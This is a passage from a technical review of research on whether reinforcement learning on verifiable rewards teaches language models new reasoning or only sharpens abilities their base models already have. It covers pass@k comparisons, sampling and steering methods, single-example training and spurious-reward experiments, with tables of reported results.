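| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
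| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share solvable in 256 attempts fell by about five points. Most of that fall came after step 150, when accuracy on new problems had almost stopped improving. The researchers also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The evidence that training fails to widen the set of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it narrows the set. The narrowing is modest and depends on how long the training runs.

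The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Trained models may fall behind at large k because their answers vary less, so extra attempts mostly repeat earlier ones. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind at large k.

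Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to test whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and it measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as the most typical of its own, so the researchers concluded that it was very likely to produce them.

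The perplexity analysis is the weakest part of their case. It used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, and an average over a long text can hide a rare but decisive choice. If a 1,000-token answer contains one token that the base model would pick once in a million times, that token raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

The contrast with distillation is more persuasive. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and this distilled model stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. So pass@k can detect when the range of problems a model can solve has widened, at least for models of this size. The result is consistent with context-directed extrapolation, because R1's solutions are new training data and supply new priors.

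### Successes without examples in the prompt

Evaluators usually prompt a base model with a few solved examples to steer its output. Yue and colleagues left out the examples to keep them from improving the base models' reasoning. They report that the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text as a result, but still solved complex problems when sampled enough times.

One of the AIME problems asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits, so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly that the two digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the digits in the top row must therefore add up to 8, then counted the 45 possibilities. Yue and colleagues picked this solution by hand from 2,048 attempts on the hardest questions, so it shows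 that the model can reason this way but not that it usually does. But the same model, again without examples, solved 34.5% of the competition problems in the MATH500 test on a single attempt.

These successes support the claim that further training adds little, because the base model already reaches most of the solutions. But they count against Lu and colleagues' claim that base models cannot reason without examples, because Qwen2.5-7B found its solutions without any. Anyone who counts these occasional solutions as evidence for the first claim must also count them as evidence against the second.

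A defender can again point to worked solutions in the pretraining data. Qwen2.5's training data is unpublished, and AIME 2024 took place before the model came out, so the data could even include the problems. However, a defender who replies this way gives up the narrow claim about examples in the prompt.

### Right answers through wrong reasoning

A large k also gives a model many chances to be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

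Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions by hand. For problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they checked every chain of thought that reached the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a valid chain for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six.

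Even when people read the solutions by hand, they can easily mistake a faulty chain of reasoning for a valid one. One solution that the paper presents as correct concerns 900 residents of a town and the things they own. Qwen2.5-7B gets a negative number of people, notices the mistake, tries again, reaches the impossible equation 900 = 1924, and on its third try gets the right answer, 73. But it has added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel in the subtraction that follows. The solution does still show a base model checking its work and starting over without examples or reinforcement learning.

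Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) based their reply on this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They applied it to one pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each chain several times, and checked some of the judgments themselves.

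The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. This suggests that memorization contributed to the base model's good results on older tests. The gap was smaller on MATH500 and AMC23, because the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

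Wen and colleagues also derive how strongly a reward for answers alone favours sound reasoning. Let c be the share of chains that are currently correct, α the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, GRPO gives these average advantages:

correct chain: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed chain: −c(α − β) / σ

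If c is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.44, and the advantages are about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. When a flawed shortcut works as well as sound reasoning, α equals β and training no longer favors sound reasoning.

This argument concerns the problems used in training, and it is compatible with sharpening, since training can make sound chains more frequent even if the base model already produced some. The case for something new therefore depends on the gap that remained after 1,024 attempts, and that gap depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge was a model that had learned from R1's long, explicit solutions, and it may have marked a base model's terser working as incomplete. The trained model still scored high when a chain counted only if every verdict on it was favourable, but this rules out only some of the judge's possible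 errors.

Guessing is also unlikely to explain all the crossing curves. Base models still overtook the trained ones in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. Together, the two papers suggest that pass@k exaggerates what base models can do on exams with short numerical answers, but nobody has measured by how much across many models.

### How training loses solutions

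Training a model by rewarding correct answers can leave it unable to solve problems it could solve before. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to small samples. An idealized learner that took every possible answer into account would make any correct solution more probable, however rare. GRPO instead samples answers in groups of perhaps eight. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, about two-thirds of the groups contain no correct answer and provide no training signal for that problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and can make the rare solution rarer, until it is no longer sampled and so can't be rewarded.

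If this explanation is right, the losses should fall mainly on problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough to find a solution by repeated sampling. To reduce these losses, Zhou tested an algorithm that kept the trained model close to the base model on training problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. In three training runs, this gave better results than ordinary GRPO both on one attempt and over many. The narrowing thus appears to be an avoidable side effect, though Zhou does not suggest that the remedy adds solutions the base model lacked.

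Even a solution that has vanished from the samples may not be beyond the model. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every solution. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can reach 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and drew 320 answers to each of 150 problems at several stages:

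| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Between steps 50 and 275, the share of solutions found fell by 67%, mostly because of a change in how the model began its solutions. When Zhou and Li supplied the start of a neglected solution, such as "4 ×", the model at step 275 completed a solution of that type 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. At step 50, it did so only 11.3% of the time with the hint. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but much less likely to start them. Pass@k can therefore fall because a model changes what it tries first, even as the underlying skill improves.

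In the same figures, whether pass@256 rose or fell depends on the starting point. It fell by a third after step 50 but still ended higher than the base model's. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so much of the early gain probably came from learning how to present an answer.

### Longer training and a teacher's help

Researchers who doubt that the base model sets a limit often cite ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. The team reported that new patterns of reasoning emerged but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k, so prolonged training did not simply reverse the earlier finding.

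Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to move the limit on purpose. Their method has three stages, which they ran three times over:

1. Sample each training problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how soon the first correct answer appears.
2. Choose between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves very rarely or not at all, and train it briefly on a teacher model's solutions to them.
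3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that suits the model's current level.

The second stage addresses the groups in which every answer is wrong. A few worked solutions may raise the success rate on these problems enough for some groups to contain a correct answer, and training can then continue using the rewards.

Cai and colleagues applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so they must also have lost 38 problems that they could solve before.

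It is hard to tell how much of this is due to reinforcement learning. Distillation alone can widen the range of solvable problems, and the teacher's solutions provide a small amount of it. The teacher's instructions also called for checking the work halfway through and considering an alternative method, habits that could help with many problems beyond the few dozen the teacher solved. Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum with the starting models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with a model that received only the teacher's solutions, which would be needed to separate the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning.

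The reported figures also have problems. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME 2024, the summary of results gives a pass@256 of 60.0% after the curriculum, but the full curve ends at 50.0%. The starting model scored 53.3%, so whether the curriculum helped depends on which figure is correct. Another starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved no AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, although Wen and colleagues found the same model good enough to judge mathematical reasoning. A limit on answer length may have cut off its answers, in which case some of the apparent widening could come from learning to finish within the limit.

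### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model that runs out of tokens scores zero, whatever it has worked out by then. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, published in October, separated this effect from the rest. The study compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their developers had started the reinforcement learning. Each model answered every problem eight times. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

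- Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often in completed answers.
- Reach is the score on problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed in the same way.

Leaving reach aside, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 72%. Of the 30-point gain, finishing more answers accounts for (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.8, or 24 points, and greater reliability accounts for 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.7), or 6 points.

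With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the trained models' change in score on physics and mathematics problems. Much of this advantage disappeared when the starting model could write more. Yang selected the problems on which a trained model had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

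Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under length limits that gave their starting models enough room to finish their answers. These 16 gained mostly in reliability, which rose on physics for every model, by 3.2 points on average. Nearly all the reinforcement learning had used mathematics, so the physics gain is some evidence of transfer. But physics problems involve a good deal of mathematics, so this is not the distant transfer that Bonial and colleagues ask for.

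Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In 121 of them, both models had a limit of 16,000 tokens, and the starting model solved 87 of these when it got 56 more attempts. In 22 of the remaining 34 cases, the difference disappeared when both models wrote new answers. In another nine, it resulted from the form of the answer, such as giving an option letter. The last three were real differences. The other 23 cases came from tests at the models' own training limits, and two of them were real differences. In total, five of the 144 cases (3.5%) were real differences.

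Comparing the solutions gave a similar result. Language models compared successful answers from trained models with failed ones from the starting models and listed steps that seemed new. Yang confirmed ten of these steps in a random sample, and nine of them also appeared in the starting model's other answers. On problems the starting model solved only some of the time, it often wrote the decisive step but failed to carry it through.

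The low figure for reach is more impressive because it comes from only eight attempts. A problem that a model solves 20% of the time has about a one in six chance of looking unsolved after eight attempts, so the definition tends to overstate what is new. But it is strict in excluding any problem on which the starting model left even one answer unfinished. Among the models with ample token limits, about a tenth of the gain came from problems that the starting model never got right and sometimes failed to finish. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 8% of those problems that the trained models had solved. Counting all such problems as reach would still leave almost every model below two points.

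The exception is ProRL v2, a successor to the NVIDIA model, which trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science. Its reach would rise to 6.7 points under the looser definition, and it produced two of the five real physics successes. Across the models, however, longer training was not associated with greater reach.

Yang also tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model new material directly, by supplementing reinforcement learning with hints, a teacher's solutions or other help in setting up physics problems. None of the forms of help that Yang could evaluate clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems, and the teacher's solutions made the results slightly worse. These results fit poorly with the gains that Cai and colleagues report, although Yang's experiment used a different subject and at most 60 training updates.

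Yang's results are hard to apply to the in-context-learning account, mainly because all 20 comparisons started from reasoning models already trained on stronger models' written solutions, not from base models. If reinforcement learning gave DeepSeek-R1 a new ability and distillation passed it on to a smaller model, that ability would be counted as part of the starting model. The results are good evidence that a further round of reinforcement learning does little to widen the range of problems a small distilled model can solve in many attempts, but much weaker evidence about what the first round added to DeepSeek-V3 Base.

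### Tiny probabilities and larger models

No number of failures can prove that a model cannot solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. After 1,024 failures, the bound is about 0.3%. The true rate could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If training raised it to nine in ten, "sharpening" would be a fair description only in the first case.

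The opposite error is also possible, since a single lucky success in 1,024 attempts counts as the base model solving a problem. Experiments on synthetic tasks can reduce both errors, because researchers can choose tasks that the starting model never solves and whose answers are hard to guess. For real exams, the best available evidence is that the starting models can solve most of the problems that small trained models solve, if given a few hundred attempts. Yang also notes that other ways of sampling from a base model reproduce much of the gain from reinforcement learning, which would be hard to explain if the base model could not already produce the solutions.

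It is less clear whether this holds for the strongest reasoning models. Most of the models in these comparisons are openly released and have at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues' own training runs lasted up to 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Size may also matter, since DeepSeek found that the R1-Zero approach did not work well on a 32-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller base model's weaker reasoning.

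In *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested running the same test on DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, because the reasoning models people use have often had supervised training as well. Guo and colleagues' published scores for that pair cover single answers and voting. They don't show how many of the problems that R1-Zero solves would also be solved by the base model in a thousand attempts.

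## Getting the same reasoning from the base model with little or no training

If reinforcement learning only helps a model use abilities it already has, methods with little or no training should bring much of the same improvement. One method is to sample a base model hundreds of times, but someone then has to pick out the right answer. Researchers have also tried to make single answers more accurate by changing the prompt, the sampling procedure, a few of the tokens or the network's activations. Others have kept the reinforcement learning but removed nearly everything the model could learn from it.

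### Examples and other text in the prompt

The in-context-learning account predicts that a base model given good worked solutions in its prompt will perform almost as well as a reasoning model. The reasoning model should gain little from the same solutions, because training has taught it to generate that kind of context itself.

Worked examples in the prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores. They may have interfered with context that the model was already supplying, or they may have led it to stop thinking too early, since R1 normally writes thousands of tokens before it answers and worked examples usually run to a few lines. Testing R1 with long examples in its own style would help to separate the two explanations. These should still lower its scores if the model is already supplying its own context, but not if the problem is that the examples were too short. Until someone rules out the second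 explanation, the drop in R1's scores is weak evidence about in-context learning.

Gains from examples are hard to interpret in base models, because their scores also depend heavily on prompt text that contains no examples. In the Spurious Rewards team's blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with meaningless "lorem ipsum" placeholder text around each question than with its default prompt. This placeholder prompt also beat every commonly used prompt the team tried. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15.0 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter version's by 24.2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, substantially lowers the scores of Qwen base models. Their accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning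 is therefore probably an underestimate.

The model cannot have learned how to do mathematics from placeholder text, so this gain is not in-context learning in the narrow sense. It fits context-directed extrapolation better, but only if meaningless text can direct the model. The result also affects how to interpret the other experiments with Qwen models, because if the usual prompt lowers a base model's score by 20 points, any method that gets it to respond normally will seem to recover a large part of what reinforcement learning adds.

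### Sharpened sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the model and the prompt alone and changed only how they drew answers. A language model gives every complete response x a probability p(x). They sampled from a sharpened distribution, in which the weight of each response is:

weight(x) = p(x)^α, with α greater than 1

With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, this procedure should have a similar effect.

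Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution with "Let" 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. It begins with "So" the other 60% of the time and then splits evenly between three continuations, so each of those three responses has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, sharpening whole responses gives "Let" a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and "So" a weight of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so "Let" becomes the more likely start. Lowering the temperature by the corresponding amount gives "Let" the same weight but gives "So" a weight of 0.6², or 0.36, which makes "So" even more likely than before. Sharpening whole responses therefore accounts for what can follow a token. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where one probable but wrong token can commit the model to a poor solution.

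Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution directly, because that would mean adding up the weights of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that needs only the ratio between two weights:

1. The model extends its draft by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the draft, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
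3. The algorithm keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how its weight compares with that of the old one, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each version.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

The procedure uses no correct answers, training problems or examples. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems:

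| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

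For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, sharpened sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%, so most of the improvement required only a change to a sampling setting. The largest advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on programming, is weak evidence for sharpening because GRPO had made that model worse than it was before training. The model was also already instruction-tuned, so it is not a base model in the usual sense.

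The answers in this experiment were short. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens with ordinary sampling, 671 after GRPO and 679 with sharpened sampling. Sharpened sampling thus nearly matched reinforcement learning that barely lengthened the model's reasoning, unlike the training that produced R1-Zero.

The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling at these lengths, and the multiple grows with the length of the answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does as well or better in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. A follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), reports better results from rewriting at the points where the model's prediction of the next token is least certain.

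For problems of this difficulty, these results support the claim that training mainly makes a base model more reliable.

### The same comparison on harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* uses the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to test sharpened sampling and several other ways to improve the base model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without supervised training first, and allowed every method up to 8,192 tokens per answer. GRPO training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

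Sharpened sampling brought no consistent gain. On AIME 2025 it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 9.58% to 13.75%, but always choosing the most likely token did about as well, at 13.33%. On AIME 2024 sharpened sampling scored 9.58%, slightly below ordinary sampling and well below the 16.67% from always choosing the most likely token. It did not help an 8-billion-parameter model on either exam. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Favouring probable text naturally has this effect, because a model that has begun to repeat itself assigns high probability to the next repetition.

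Even on the easier MATH-500, sharpened sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training, compared with 87% in Karan and Du's experiment. Part of the discrepancy arises because *What RL Brings to Reasoning* uses a temperature of 0.6 for its baseline, which already sharpens the output somewhat. Karan and Du's method closes 61% of the remaining gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when measured from their own low-temperature results. That is still well above 27%, so differences in the models or the training must account for the rest.

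The other interventions on the AIME problems had very different effects:

| What the researchers did to the base model | Accuracy | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% | 0% |
| Forced "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule | 4.48% | Below zero |
| Forced the first word to be "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Forced "Alright", then the base model's favourite token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 51% |
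| Used the trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Replaced it with the trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model almost always opens with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model begins in many ways, often with a calculation. Forcing the first word to be "Alright" recovered over a third of the gain, although the word carries no information about the problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites other work that traces this opening to Qwen3's training data. If that is right, "Alright" works much as a prompt would under the in-context-learning account, by making the model continue the kind of text in which careful solutions follow that word. The effect is sensitive to small changes in the forced text, however, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

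The largest gain came from running both models at every step. When both ranked the same next token highest, the base model sampled as usual. When they differed, at about 4% of positions, the trained model's choice went into the text. The combined output was also more varied than the trained model's, and with 256 attempts the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for either model alone.

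### Whether few changed tokens mean little learning

Although 96% of the text still came from the base model, this does not show that reinforcement learning taught the model very little. Answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% comes to about 250 changes per answer, and the trained model chose each one based on all the preceding text. A weak chess player would play far better if a grandmaster corrected one move in 25, but that would not mean the grandmaster knew only slightly more than the player. Many of the tokens on which the models agree are also trivial, such as the end of a word or the closing bracket of a formula.

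The controls show that choosing the right token matters more than knowing where to intervene. When the researchers used the trained model only to locate the disagreements and inserted the base model's most likely token there, accuracy was only 1.5 points higher than with the "Alright" opening. The base model's confidence is already a good indicator of where training changes the predictions most. The base model can therefore partly identify the difficult decisions, but it often chooses differently from the trained model.

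Simple rules could not make those decisions either. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model about 0.3 times, so the researchers made the base model write it more often. Forcing "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens lowered accuracy to 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Forcing it after an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.26%. Pauses and similar opening words made up about 2% of the tokens the trained model changed in a sample of successful answers. About three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, and nobody has worked out which of these matter.

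The experiment does show that the base model can carry out most of a solution if something else steers it. This is awkward for the account because Bonial and colleagues credit the Apply part of a few-shot task to the person who wrote the examples. In the borrowing experiment, the trained model does that part instead of a person. It chooses the direction at each difficult point, and the base model follows. The ability to choose may still be extrapolation from training data, but the base model did not show it on its own.

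### Steering the base model from inside

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened on the network's internal activity instead of its text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes another network's activity as a combination of a few recurring features. Their method has three steps:

1. The autoencoder sorts the sentences in a trained model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
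2. For each category, the researchers find a vector (a list of numbers) that makes the base model write in that way when they add it to the model's internal activity.
3. The base model then answers new problems. Wherever it and the trained model prefer different next tokens, the trained model's internal activity determines which vector to add.

They used this method on nine pairs of models. The gains on MATH500 depended strongly on how developers had trained the reasoning model:

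| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
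| QwQ 32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. This conclusion agrees with the pass@k results for the two kinds of training.

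Steering affected only 5% to 12% of the tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning. The gains depended on the choice of vector. For the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter pairs, steering towards a random category closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. A general disturbance of the network therefore does not explain the gains.

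The division into "how" and "when" is less clean than the title suggests. Venhoff and colleagues fitted each vector to tokens that the trained model would write, so a vector may carry some of what training added as well as what the base model already knew. Although steering closed 76% of the gap on average, for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models it closed around 90% on school word problems but only about half on the two harder tests. The starting scores also look too low, since the 32-billion-parameter base model got 69% of the word problems right, while the smaller 14-billion-parameter one got 77%. Some of the recovered gap may therefore come from correcting badly formatted answers.

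The trained model also has to be present throughout, as with borrowed tokens. If knowing when to check a result or change approach accounts for the difference between solving 61% of the problems and solving 96%, then a model that learns "only when" to do these things is learning a large part of how to solve the problems.

### Habits present before training

If the separate reasoning steps come from the base model, reinforcement learning should work better on base models that already take them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by training Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the Countdown number puzzle for 250 steps of reinforcement learning each. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

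Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen's outputs showed four behaviors more often than Llama's: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The difference was especially clear for verification and backtracking. Even Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, rarely backtracked.

Any difference between the two models could explain this result, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed Llama. They first trained it on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen habits, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. It did equally well when all of those solutions reached wrong answers, so it could not have been copying correct solutions. When it was trained instead on filler of the same length without the habits, its final score was about 30% to 35%.

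When the solutions showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two. Rewarding only correct answers can thus select the habits that help with a particular task, if the model already has them.

Further training on mathematical web pages rich in these habits also let Llama keep up with Qwen. This is good evidence for the account's view that a model's abilities depend on the text it was trained on. Reinforcement learning alone did not give Llama the missing habits, at least not within 250 steps. But the finding concerns small models and one puzzle, and the researchers identified the habits by their wording, so a model that wrote "let me check" may not have checked anything.

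### Features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion by examining activity inside the network. It follows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of reinforcement learning, using a sparse autoencoder that distinguishes 24,576 features. A feature scores highly if it is more active on words associated with reasoning than on other words. Thirteen features had scores that started near zero and rose steadily, which the paper presents as direct evidence that training builds new reasoning abilities rather than only amplifying old ones.

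Four of the 13 have a clear interpretation. They respond to the phrase that introduces a final answer, to headings such as "Identify the condition", to "we can write" before an equation, and to words such as "test" and "using" that introduce a step. These look more like conventions for setting out a solution than new ways of solving problems, and the text used to train a base model on mathematics certainly contains all of them.

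The measurement can't establish that the features were new either. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the final model and measured the early scores on the first checkpoints of the reinforcement learning run, not on the base model. Because the autoencoder's features are fitted to the final model's activity, a feature would appear to be missing if the base model represented the same thing in a slightly different direction. A feature also scores near zero either when it is inactive or when it is equally active on reasoning words and other words. A fairer test would train the autoencoder on activity from both models and then switch the 13 features off to see whether accuracy falls.

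Another result in the same paper suggests that the number of new features is a poor indicator of ability. The researchers trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems and counted the features that emerged in only one of them. The model trained on hard problems had 35, the easy one 5 and the medium one 4. Yet the model trained on hard problems had the lowest average score, barely above the base model's. Many of the features that its training strengthened responded to superficial things, such as the letters that label points in geometry.

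### Training on a single problem

If the knowledge is already in the base model, very little reinforcement learning might be enough to bring it out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one geometry problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

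Another problem that worked well for training is to find the speed V of the wind on a sail of area A, where the pressure is P = kAV³. The first set of figures gives k = 1/256, and the second gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. The base model already gave this answer in 58% of its attempts. Training on this problem can hardly have taught the model new mathematics, let alone the algebra, geometry and number theory in which its scores improved.

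The model's accuracy on the wind problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Late in the run, its answers to the training problem contained a correct calculation surrounded by multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate. The model was evidently not generalizing from a polished solution to the wind problem.

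Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward. Training with the dataset's own answer, 12.8, which is slightly wrong, brought the MATH500 score to 74.8%. Rewarding the more accurate 12.7 gave 73.4%, and rewarding 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes produced, gave 57.0%. Rewarding 929725, which the model almost never produced, still gave 64.4%, although almost no output earned a reward. The training objective also contained a term that encourages varied output, and this term alone raised the score to 63.4%.

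A large part of the improvement therefore did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Before training, the model sometimes got stuck repeating one word and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain, whether from training on one example or thousands, to fixing such formatting failures. The roughly 10-point difference between 64.4% and 74.8% is a better estimate of what rewarding correct answers added in this experiment.

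The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the wind problem. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%, so the model gained little from this kind of training with either one problem or the full set.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept a full set of training problems but replaced the reward with something uninformative or misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five kinds of reward:

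| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 points |
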